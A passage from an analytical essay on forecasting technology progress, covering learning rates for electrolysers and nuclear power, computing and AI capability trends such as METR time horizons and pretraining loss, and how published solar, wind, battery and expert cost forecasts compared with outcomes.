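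Atouife and Jenkins use the same learning rate whether or not PEM stacks can benefit from experience with alkaline ones, which is why PEM stacks get cheaper faster when they can't. For an older technology, a forecaster would estimate the rate from past costs, and a different measure of experience would lead to a different rate. The change in the rate would largely offset the change in measured experience as long as growth continued at its old pace. Electrolysers have too little history for this, so Atouife and Jenkins borrow a rate from other mass-produced technologies. But a learning rate estimated with one measure of experience may be wrong for another.

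Most of the investment in an electrolyser project goes to costs outside the stack, such as supporting equipment, engineering and construction. Atouife and Jenkins assume a learning rate of 10% for these costs. They estimate that reducing them to $1,000 per kilowatt in the United States would take about 54 GW of American projects if each region learns only from its own projects, or 189 GW worldwide if all regions learn from one another. The United States would have to build only part of the global total.

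For an American plant that runs half the time, the choices about the stack and the other costs together change the estimated cost of hydrogen by about $0.75 per kilogram. Hydrogen made from natural gas in the United States often costs only about $1 per kilogram.

Atouife and Jenkins consider local learning a defensible starting point for these costs, because they depend on local workers, permits and regulations. They note that the non-equipment costs of rooftop solar are still much higher in the United States than in Germany or Australia. But the convergence that Baumgärtner and Farmer found suggests that some experience crosses borders after a delay. At least for solar, learning that spreads gradually between countries seems more realistic than purely local or purely global learning, though nobody yet knows how quickly it would spread for electrolysers.

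### Rising costs and physical limits

Nuclear power shows that not every technology gets cheaper with experience. Atouife and Jenkins note that its costs have increased globally over time, although evidence from South Korea suggests that a country can still learn from its own projects and that rising costs are not inevitable.

Nuclear plants are complex and customised, so Malhotra and Schmidt's scheme predicts slow progress. But slow progress alone wouldn't make costs rise, and in the model by McNerney and colleagues they can't rise, because engineers reject every change that increases the total cost. The rise in nuclear costs must come from something else, such as higher wages or stricter safety requirements. If experience reduces costs by 2% a year and new requirements add 5%, costs still rise by about 3% a year. Nuclear power is therefore strong evidence against a universal law of falling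 costs, but weaker evidence that nobody learns from building reactors.

Wright's formula can describe rising costs if its exponent is positive, but if either sign is allowed, the formula no longer predicts that a new technology will get cheaper. Schmidt sees small modular reactors as an attempt to make nuclear power simpler and more standardised, so that it might improve more like a factory product. They would test the theory if companies built enough of them.

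Physical limits can also slow cost declines. A solar module that converts 20% of sunlight into electricity can become at most five times as efficient, by converting all of it. Even that impossible gain would sustain a 12% annual cost decline for only about 13 years. Any further decline would have to come from making panels more cheaply, but panels need materials such as aluminium, which has been getting cheaper by only about 2% a year. Coal power has a similar limit, because even if a plant cost nothing to build, its electricity would cost at least as much as the coal it burned.

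When one design reaches its limit, the service it provides can keep improving through another. In Triulzi and Magee's data, the amount of light per dollar from incandescent bulbs improved by about 5% a year from 1883 to 1990. LEDs, which produce light in a different way, increased their light per lamp by about 44% a year. These rates aren't directly comparable because the measures differ, but a forecaster who considered only incandescent bulbs would have missed the most important change in the cost of lighting.

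Assuming a limit without good evidence can also lead to large errors. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that most energy-economy models overestimated the cost of the transition because they underestimated progress in renewables. A component whose cost has stayed flat for decades, such as wind turbine installation, is much better evidence for a cost floor than a general feeling that costs can't keep falling.

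## Computing and AI: trends that changed speed

In the random-walk model, a technology's drift never changes. Computing is a hard test of this assumption because its records go back more than a century and its drift has changed at least twice.

### Two centuries of computing

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, measured computing performance relative to its cost in money or labour, from hand calculation to modern machines. Performance improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure. Very little of this improvement came before the Second World War. In an earlier version, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), Nordhaus estimated that performance improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the war, or about 2.3% a year, and then by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001.

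A forecaster in 1940 who extrapolated the previous century's trend would have expected a fourfold improvement by 2001. Performance actually improved by 55% a year, or about 400-billion-fold. The random-walk model's prediction intervals would have missed this too. The outcome would have been within two standard deviations of the forecast only if pre-war performance had typically risen or fallen by a factor of 3.6 every year.

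The change from mechanical to electronic machines may not be enough to explain the break, because new devices don't always bring a new trend. In *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, Koh and Magee (2006) collected more than a century of data on how well machines store, transport and process information. They found generally continuous progress in all three, even though the leading devices changed.

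Continuous progress can still speed up. In *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) analysed six trends from Koh and Magee's data, five of which start in the nineteenth century. They could reject a constant rate of improvement for all six, but not growth with ever shorter doubling times. But a single large break in the 1940s might also lead a test to reject a constant rate. The two explanations give very different forecasts, because the rate would stay the same after a single break but keep rising if doubling times kept getting shorter.

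More recent data point to a slowdown, at least in hardware. Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018) put the historical fall in the cost of manufacturing a transistor at 20 to 30% a year, and reviewed evidence that the decline had slowed. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022) covered 470 graphics processors, the type of chip most used for AI, released between 2006 and 2021. Performance per dollar rose about 32% a year, doubling every 2.5 years or so. That gives a 16-fold improvement in ten years, compared with 80-fold at Nordhaus's rate of 55% a year. Nordhaus measured performance differently, so only part of the gap may be a real slowdown.

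### What a change in drift does to a forecast

Suppose the drift changes by δ just after someone makes a forecast. The change adds δτ to the error at horizon τ, so it matters more every year. The prediction interval also widens with the horizon, so at long horizons the extra error approaches a fixed number of standard deviations:

δ√m / K

As before, m is the estimation window and K the volatility. An interval can therefore cover a change in drift that is small compared with K/√m, the standard error of the estimated drift. With the volatility of solar modules (0.15) and m = 5, a change of 0.10 approaches 1.5 standard deviations, which is unremarkable. With m = 33 it approaches 3.8, which is far outside the usual interval. A longer record narrows the interval but makes the forecast depend more on the drift staying the same.

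Farmer and Lafond's intervals allow for somewhat more than this, because they chose the autocorrelation to match real forecast errors, some of which came from broken trends. The intervals cover changes of the size and frequency found in their 53 technologies, but not a change like the one in computing during the 1940s.

A change in drift that happened before the forecast causes a different problem, because the estimation window may include years from the old trend. If the drift changed by δ exactly s years ago and the window is longer than s, the mean squared error becomes:

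K²(τ + τ²/m) + τ²δ²[(m − s)/m]²

As the window gets longer, the first part falls and the second part rises. The next table shows the typical miss of a ten-year forecast when K = 0.15 and the change came five years ago. The typical miss is the square root of this error, converted to a factor.

| Yearly changes in the window | No change in drift | Change of 0.05 | Change of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
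| 5 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 33 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

The long window is still slightly better after a change of 0.05, even though 28 of its 33 years come from the old trend. After a change of 0.10, the short window is better. But the forecaster would struggle to tell which case applies. The difference between the average rates for the 28 old years and the five new ones has a standard error of 0.073, so even a true change of 0.10 would usually not be statistically significant. It would also raise the estimated volatility only from 0.150 to 0.154. After such a change, a forecaster using the long window would report a typical miss of a factor of 1.7 when the real figure was 2.7.

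### How METR measures AI performance

AI researchers face this choice of window with much shorter records. One of their best-known trends comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a human expert needs, regardless of how long the AI takes.

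METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation:

1. Skilled professionals attempt a range of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, or an estimate where it has no reliable times.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
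4. The time horizon is the point where this curve crosses 50%.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds in about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

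Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, reaching about an hour by March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

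### Seven hours against twenty-seven

A forecaster who started from one hour in March 2025 and assumed a doubling every seven months would have predicted about 7 hours (2^(20/7)) for November 2026.

| Assumed doubling time | Horizon after 20 months |
|---|---|
| 7 months (the trend from 2019 to 2025) | 7 hours |
| 5.3 months (fast end of METR's confidence interval for that trend) | 14 hours |
| 4.2 months | 27 hours |
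| 3.6 months (reported in November 2026) | 47 hours |

The simple forecast was too low by a factor of almost four. A shock of ordinary size could explain the error, although it looks like a clear change in drift. Doubling every seven months is a drift of 1.19 a year in natural logarithms, for which Farmer and Lafond's relation between drift and volatility would suggest a volatility of about 0.92. With the drift estimated from six yearly changes, one standard deviation of forecast error at 20 months is a factor of 3.8, so the observed 27 hours is just inside the resulting range of 1.9 to 28 hours.

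That calculation applies a relation derived from falling costs to a different kind of measure and a faster rate than any in the original sample. METR's early results also varied less around their trend than a volatility of 0.92 implies, so an interval based on their own scatter would have been narrower and might well have missed the actual outcome. But with only six years of data, nobody could have estimated the volatility precisely.

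The two horizons also come from different sets of tasks, and changing the tasks can change the trend. When METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models were the same. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The lengths of the longest tasks are the least certain, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

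METR had to keep adding harder tasks because the old set was running out of them. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the January set, so measuring a 27-hour horizon required new tasks. If the new tasks are harder relative to the time they take humans, the same model will have a shorter horizon on them. The true gap between the horizon and the seven-hour forecast could be larger or smaller than it appears.

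Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than the horizons themselves. If every task took people twice as long as METR thought, every horizon would double, but the rate of growth would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) found that doubling times moved by less than 10% under several treatments of these errors, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't test one possible bias. If METR used stronger experts for harder tasks, the error would grow with task length and could distort the doubling time too.

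A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons without assuming that it does. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

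The uneven unit might explain some of the apparent acceleration in 2024. On METR's January tasks, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later. It doubled every 2.5 months, mostly within the easy range. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes after another nine months, a doubling every 3.7 months. The uneven unit can't explain this later growth, because all of it was above the easy range.

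### One speed-up or several

Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress accelerated on three of four other measures around the time reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem in text before answering, and they relied more on reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful answers. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, perhaps because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools.

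Trends for "the best AI model" combine several companies' records, which can make changes in speed difficult to interpret. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), by the blogger nostalgebraist, separates the companies' results on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024. Anthropic's also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025, after which Anthropic took the lead. Someone who looks only at the leading model could mistake these two changes, one at each company, for two successive accelerations of the whole field.

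The cause of Anthropic's speed-up matters for forecasts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment that progress there was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. If that is right, better models could speed up research further and the drift could keep rising. Nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic was late to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning. The drift might then stay at its new level, or fall once that source of improvement ran out. A year of data after the break isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

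Progress on benchmarks may also differ from progress on ordinary work. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them in October. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is 33 times as great when extrapolated from benchmarks as it is on OpenAI's internal work.

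A constant gap would delay forecasts without changing the trend. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 33 is a delay of about 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. If this continued, benchmark trends would become steadily less useful for forecasting real work, but four months is too short to show that it will.

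AI models are also weaker at tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in one of its tests useful. The newest models did reach a "borderline" standard on such tasks, up from clearly inadequate a year earlier. It is much harder to fit a doubling time to ratings like these than to scores on tasks that a computer can mark.

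### The break in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems. In pretraining, an AI company trains a model to predict text, before training it to be useful. Loss measures how poorly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. The usual unit, log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next piece of text. Measuring loss doesn't require knowing how long tasks take humans, and researchers can use the same test text for many years. But loss has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly.

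OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two joined straight lines to these data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fitted decline over the nine months after the break was 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

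Choosing the break date to fit the data tends to exaggerate the size of the break, and few models came after it. Still, chance alone seems unlikely to produce a sevenfold change. A more serious objection is that the acceleration could be temporary. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research in a short time.

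If so, the fall in loss is closer to a one-off shock than to a change in drift. A forecaster would keep the new, lower level but return to the old slope once OpenAI had caught up, and would expect loss to fall by 0.022 over the next year, compared with 0.156 if the faster rate lasts. Data from models trained after the catch-up would distinguish the two explanations, unless AI-assisted research caused a further acceleration in the meantime.

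Loss also leaves out much of what makes models useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. This helps explain why time horizons grew quickly in 2025 while OpenAI's loss was still falling slowly.

The break in loss is also missing from two broad indices of AI capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis about why. Models may differ in how well they use long outputs, so a model that is much better at predicting the next piece of text may not improve as much at long tasks. Until someone tests this hypothesis, a forecaster shouldn't assume that the sevenfold acceleration in loss will carry over to other measures.

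### Extrapolation and judgement

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress in 2025 and 2026. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts covering 18 months. Superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) and the public were furthest off. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts were closer but still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

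These results don't show whether extrapolation beats judgement, because Todd compared groups of people, not methods. The leaders may have done well because they could see unreleased models. They also have reasons to be optimistic in public, which would have hurt their accuracy if progress had been slower. All the groups were forecasting the same unexpectedly fast period, so their errors amount to far fewer independent tests than there were questions.

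Forecasts of METR's time horizon allow a more direct comparison. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically and every 135 days in 2025 alone. The table extends both trends from GPT-5's horizon to November 2026. It also includes three figures for the end of 2026 from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

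| Forecast | Made in | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Historical trend, from GPT-5 | August 2025 | 10 hours |
| 2025 trend, from GPT-5 | August 2025 | 24 hours |
| Long-run trend, according to Cotra | January 2026 | under 20 hours |
| Cotra's median, adjusted upwards by judgement | January 2026 | 24 hours |
| Cotra's revised guess | March 2026 | over 100 hours |
| Reported for public models | November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

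The short-window extrapolation did about as well as Cotra's adjusted median, and both did better than the long-run trends. But choosing the short window was a judgement. Longer windows usually reduced errors for ordinary technologies, and a forecaster who followed that pattern here would have chosen the worse forecast.

Cotra raised her estimate in March because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. It could sometimes solve 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. The November figure doesn't refute her higher guess, because she was guessing about tasks like those in the old set, and METR could no longer measure such long horizons reliably on those tasks.

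A forecaster can also misjudge progress on a benchmark by assuming that its score rises steadily with ability. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. If many problems are similarly difficult, a moderate gain in ability can take a model from solving a few to solving most. After that, the score has little room to rise, however fast AI improves.

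## How published forecasts turned out

Researchers run hindcasts when they already know the outcomes, and that knowledge can influence their choices. Farmer and Lafond, for example, chose an autocorrelation of 0.63 because it matched past forecast errors. Nobody can adjust a published forecast this way. However, few published forecasts of technology costs have reached the dates they were made for, and most of those that have are about energy.

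### Solar electricity

Nagy and colleagues published a forecast for electricity from household solar systems alongside their comparison of six laws. They fitted Moore's law to costs from 1977 to 2009 and extended the line:

| Year | Forecast cost per kWh | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 cents | 3 to 12 cents |
| 2030 | 2 cents | 0.4 to 11 cents |

The range shows the typical size of an error, so perhaps half of such forecasts should fall outside it. A 95% prediction interval would be much wider.

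The best global cost figures are for large solar plants. According to Nagy and colleagues, electricity from these plants typically costs about two-thirds as much, which puts the forecast for them at 4 cents in 2020. Interpolating between 2020 and 2030 gives about 2.3 cents for 2025, with a range of roughly 0.8 to 7 cents.

The actual cost in 2025 was 4.4 cents, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) report *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026). If the forecast is in dollars of about 2010, soon after its data end, the actual cost in the same dollars was about 3 cents. On that assumption, large solar plants were about 30% more expensive than forecast, which is a small error after 16 years.

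The result depends heavily on how costs are averaged across countries. China lowers IRENA's weighted average because it builds a large share of the world's plants and solar power is cheap there. Baumgärtner and Farmer weight every country equally and find an average of 9.7 cents in 2022, or about 8 cents in 2010 dollars. That is about two and a half times the interpolated forecast for large plants for that year, and slightly above the forecast's range. A weighted average seems fairer for judging a forecast of what the world pays for solar power, but costs in a typical country were considerably higher.

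Nagy and colleagues also had to interpret a recent rise in solar costs, caused partly by expensive materials. Industry experts correctly expected the rise to be brief.

### Solar modules in 2025

Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar modules is easier to score because it comes with a probability distribution. Starting from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt, their formula gives a median of $0.25 for 2025 and a 95% prediction interval from about $0.05 to $1.23, all in 2013 dollars.

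The average world spot price was $0.09 at the end of 2025, according to ITRPV (2026), an annual technology roadmap by the solar industry. That is about $0.065 in 2013 dollars, after adjusting for a rise of about 39% in US consumer prices. The log price had fallen by 0.21 a year, about twice the forecast rate of 0.10.

The actual price was therefore about a quarter of the median forecast, or 1.6 standard deviations below it. The formula gave only a 5% chance of a price that low. It was inside the 95% interval, but it would have been outside if Farmer and Lafond had assumed little or no autocorrelation:

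| Autocorrelation (θ) | Standard deviation of log price | Actual price, in standard deviations below the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 2.2 |
| 0.05 (estimated from the modules' own record) | 0.63 | 2.1 |
| 0.23 (used in the later forecast by Lafond and colleagues) | 0.72 | 1.9 |
| 0.63 (chosen to match errors for many technologies) | 0.82 | 1.6 |

Farmer and Lafond's interval had seemed too wide given the modules' own record. The outcome suggests that the wider interval was a good choice, although a single price isn't enough to determine θ.

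How accurate the forecasts look also depends on the market. US modules cost just over $0.28 per watt in the three months to November 2025, according to PV Tech, while S&P Global put the price of one common type at about $0.33 in December. In 2013 dollars, these prices are $0.20 and $0.24, very close to the median forecast. But import duties raise US prices, so the world price is a better measure of progress in making modules. In late 2024, the average US price was almost three times the world price, according to NREL, a US energy laboratory.

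Even the world price may exaggerate that progress, because factories had far too much capacity. ITRPV estimates that they could have made about 1,460 gigawatts of modules in 2025, but they shipped only 706. PV Tech's *The PV Review, 2025* (2025) described prices as untenably low. Even if a price that manufacturers could sustain had been 50% higher, it would still have been 1.1 standard deviations below the median, so the glut probably explains only part of the miss.

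Solar electricity costs are less sensitive to module prices, and they also fell faster than the rate forecast for modules. Farmer and Lafond used a 2013 cost of 17.7 cents per kWh. At the modules' forecast rate, this would have fallen to 5.3 cents by 2025, while IRENA's figure is about 3.2 cents in 2013 dollars.

An interval as wide as $0.05 to $1.23 is likely to contain the actual price. It even includes the 2013 price, so it didn't rule out twelve years without progress. A better score is the probability that the forecast gave to prices close to the actual one, because a wider interval spreads its probability over more prices. Farmer and Lafond's forecast gave those prices about 30 times as much probability as a forecast of no change with the same spread, and about twice as much as their own trend without autocorrelation. So the trend was very useful here, even though its median was almost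 four times the actual price.

Their median forecast for 2030 was $0.15, but the module price has already fallen well below that. They gave a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, which would now require the price to rise more than twelvefold in five years.

### When costs stopped falling

In 2022, Way and colleagues published cost forecasts for solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, using a version of Wright's law with error ranges. They also ran hindcasts from earlier dates using the true deployment figures, and most later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell inside the 95% intervals. The published forecasts run to 2050, so only their first few years can be checked so far.

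Solar, wind and battery costs had all been falling by nearly 10% a year for decades. Recent results are mixed:

| Technology | Change in 2024 | Cost in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar electricity | Up 0.6% | $44 per MWh, up from $43 |
| Onshore wind electricity | Up 3% | $33 per MWh, down from $34 |
| Offshore wind electricity | Up 4% | $78 per MWh |
| Large four-hour batteries, installed | – | $140 per kWh, down nearly 30% |

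The 2024 changes come from IRENA's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025), and most of the 2025 figures from Dardour and colleagues.

The pause in solar costs is compatible with the old trend. Costs rose by about 3% between 2023 and 2025, whereas a continued decline of 10% a year would have lowered them by 19%. If the cost of solar electricity is as volatile as that of solar modules, this gap is about 0.9 standard deviations over two years. Dardour and colleagues say solar and onshore wind costs have stabilised because the technologies are mature, and expect slower declines up to 2035. They may be right, but two years of data are weak evidence for a permanent slowdown.

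Module prices also rose in 2025, by about 9%. Cumulative shipments grew by 29% that year, so Wright's law, with the exponent of −0.38 that Lafond and colleagues estimated, predicted a fall of about 9%. The miss was about 1.25 standard deviations, which isn't unusual for one year. The price rise followed a very large drop in 2023 and 2024 and the Chinese government's attempts to limit oversupply.

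IRENA reports that building solar and onshore wind plants became more than 10% cheaper in 2024. Electricity costs still rose that year because changes in the plants' expected output, financing costs and the mix of countries building them outweighed the savings.

Way and colleagues see an advantage in extrapolating the total cost of electricity, because the trend includes past changes in interest rates and plant output, which are difficult to forecast separately. But Baumgärtner and Farmer found that the yearly payments investors need fell by about 1% a year in most countries from the 1990s to 2020. These payments then rose sharply after 2022. A forecast based on the earlier period would treat falling interest rates as technological progress.

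Baumgärtner and Farmer's method avoids this error by forecasting equipment separately, but their wind forecast shows how confusing global averages can be. Their cost floor for wind is about $35 per MWh in 2020 dollars, yet IRENA's weighted average for 2025 is already about $27 in the same dollars. The two studies average costs differently, and Baumgärtner and Farmer's equal-weighted average for wind was $112 in 2022. Their floor therefore can't be compared directly with IRENA's figures, and IRENA's lower average doesn't refute the forecast of a floor.

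Battery costs have fallen faster than the historical trend. Dardour and colleagues report that large battery installations cost about 95% less in 2025 than in 2010, an average fall of 18% a year. These figures cover whole installations, whereas Way and colleagues forecast the cost of battery cells, so the figures support the direction of the forecast more than its exact level.

Electrolysers are the hardest of the four technologies to judge. Their cost record is short and volatile, and Way and colleagues found that hindcasts were less accurate for electrolysers than for the other technologies. The intervals were wide enough to allow for this, but they didn't include uncertainty about whose production counts as experience, which made a large difference to the forecasts by Atouife and Jenkins.

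### Climate models and energy agencies

Governments often rely on integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate to estimate what it would take to meet a climate target. Their projections of solar costs were much less accurate than extrapolating a simple trend. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, made by nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of building solar plants would fall from 2010 to 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year.

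The next table shows how large the difference becomes after ten years. It includes a fall of 10% a year, roughly the long-run trend for solar modules.

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost in 2020 of a plant that cost $100 in 2010 | Projected cost relative to actual |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (average projection) | $77 | 3.9 times |
| 6% (above every projection) | $54 | 2.7 times |
| 10% (approximate long-run trend) | $35 | 1.8 times |
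| 15% (actual) | $20 | – |

Even the trend was too pessimistic, but by much less than the model projections. According to Way and colleagues, a 2010 forecast of 2020 solar costs that used a simple version of Wright's law was also far more accurate than those projections. They found that the International Energy Agency had consistently overestimated solar costs too, even in its most optimistic scenarios.

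Modellers can fairly reply that these were projections under stated assumptions and that they never meant them as forecasts, but that doesn't help a government that used them to estimate what a climate policy would cost. The 2,905 projections also come from only nine teams with similar methods, so they provide far less evidence than 2,905 independent projections would.

Many of the models included Wright's law, but their errors came mainly from limits that modellers added to it. A model that minimises the cost of the energy system and accounts for future costs may build solar plants extremely quickly, because building them makes later plants cheaper. To prevent this, modellers limited how fast solar power could grow or set a floor on its cost. Way and colleagues show that actual costs have repeatedly fallen below such floors. The models did better for fossil fuels, whose costs have no long-run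 trend to underestimate.

Newer projections are closer to the trend. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their own forecasts with about 570 scenarios from 13 models in the database of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. For each scenario, they forecast US investment costs in 2040 from the solar or wind capacity assumed in that scenario.

For solar, 85% of the scenarios had costs above Baumgärtner and Farmer's median. A few had less solar capacity in 2040 than the world has now. The scenarios' wind costs were close to the median, with 38% above it.

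Baumgärtner and Farmer found that much of the difference for solar came from outdated starting costs. If a model starts with a cost that is 50% too high and applies the correct rate of decline, its projection will stay 50% too high in every later year. After they corrected the starting costs, most scenarios agreed well with their median forecast. This is encouraging because old data are much easier to replace than a faulty model. However, the agreement doesn't show that either set of forecasts is right, and nobody will know until 2040.

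The scenarios also covered too narrow a range. Most wind scenarios were inside Baumgärtner and Farmer's 50% interval, and no solar scenario was below the 15th percentile of their forecast. A planner who treated the scenarios as the full range of possible costs would be unprepared for very cheap solar power.

### Experts and extrapolation

Forecasters can also ask experts for a range of likely costs, a method called expert elicitation. Meng, Way, Verdolini and colleagues (2021) tested this method against Moore's and Wright's laws in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They compared forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. The elicitations in their database date from 2007 to 2016, and no forecast extended more than ten years ahead.

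The laws did better overall than the experts. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the laws' median forecasts were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Their 5th–95th percentile ranges also contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did.

Neither result is decisive. If the two methods were equally good, a given method would still win at least five of six comparisons 11% of the time. That calculation treats the technologies as independent, but Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, pointed out that their costs are correlated. The laws' ranges should also contain the outcome more often if they are wider, and Meng and colleagues found that experts' ranges were generally narrower in forecasts for 2030.

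The experts' ranges were too narrow if they contained the actual cost much less often than they should have, which is a serious fault in a forecast that people use to plan for risks. Some experts did better than others, and some ranges included the actual cost.

Both methods underestimated progress for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that widespread policies and market changes had sped up progress across the energy sector. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, by contrast, long-range forecasts tended to overestimate progress. Correcting for that earlier bias would have made these energy forecasts worse.

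*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* compares surveys of wind experts from 2015 and 2020. Costs fell far faster between the surveys than the first group had expected, and the 2020 survey put future costs 50% below the earlier predictions. Extrapolating the long-term learning rate would also have underestimated the decline. Berkeley Lab, a US research laboratory, estimated that the learning rate for onshore wind had been 35 to 46% over the previous five years, two to four times its long-term average.

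Expert forecasts were much less accurate for batteries. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* discusses a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks. Together, these forecasts suggested that battery packs would cost around $100 per kWh in 2050, but the market reached that price in 2024. The paper recommends using a learning curve fitted to past battery prices instead.

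Experts may avoid dramatic forecasts partly to protect their reputations. Gambhir, a researcher who has compared ways of forecasting technology costs, told Quartz that experts could be ridiculed for predicting an 80% fall in costs in ten years, even though the cost of solar power had already fallen that fast. Concern for reputation doesn't affect a formula, which extrapolates steep and slow declines in the same way.

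Experts aren't always too cautious, though. In a 2008 study by Curtright and colleagues, experts estimated the probability that solar modules would cost less than $0.30 per watt in 2030. Farmer and Lafond found these estimates comparable overall to their own forecast of about 75%. World prices are already far below $0.30 per watt.

Experts may also be more useful when they aren't asked to predict costs. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex a technology's parts were and how much customisation they needed, then converted the ratings into learning rates using Malhotra and Schmidt's classification. For solar power, onshore wind and concentrated solar power (which uses mirrors to collect heat), the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs 83 to 100% of the time. The method could help with technologies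 that have no cost history. But this test, too, used outcomes that were already known, and experts who know that solar modules became cheap may rate them as simpler than they would have in 1980.

### Nuclear power and the choice of cases

Experts made the opposite mistake with US nuclear power. For decades, their cost forecasts were about three times too low, so experts can't correct for past errors simply by lowering all their forecasts. Farmer and Lafond suggest several possible reasons for biased forecasts, including vested interests and a tendency to follow other experts.

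Extrapolation might not have given a clear early warning about nuclear costs either. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the log cost of nuclear electricity rose by an average of 0.13 a year, with a volatility of 0.22. After five yearly changes, the standard error of the average would have been almost 0.10, so a forecaster could easily have mistaken the rise for random variation. But a forecaster who used the trend would have had no reason to predict a steep decline, and each further year of rising costs would have raised the forecast.

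Most of the successful forecasts are for solar power, so they aren't independent of each other. The same fall in module prices helped the forecasts by Nagy and colleagues, by Farmer and Lafond, and by the forecaster who used Wright's law in 2010. It also accounts for the climate models' worst errors. Wind power and batteries add some evidence, but they benefited from many of the same policies.

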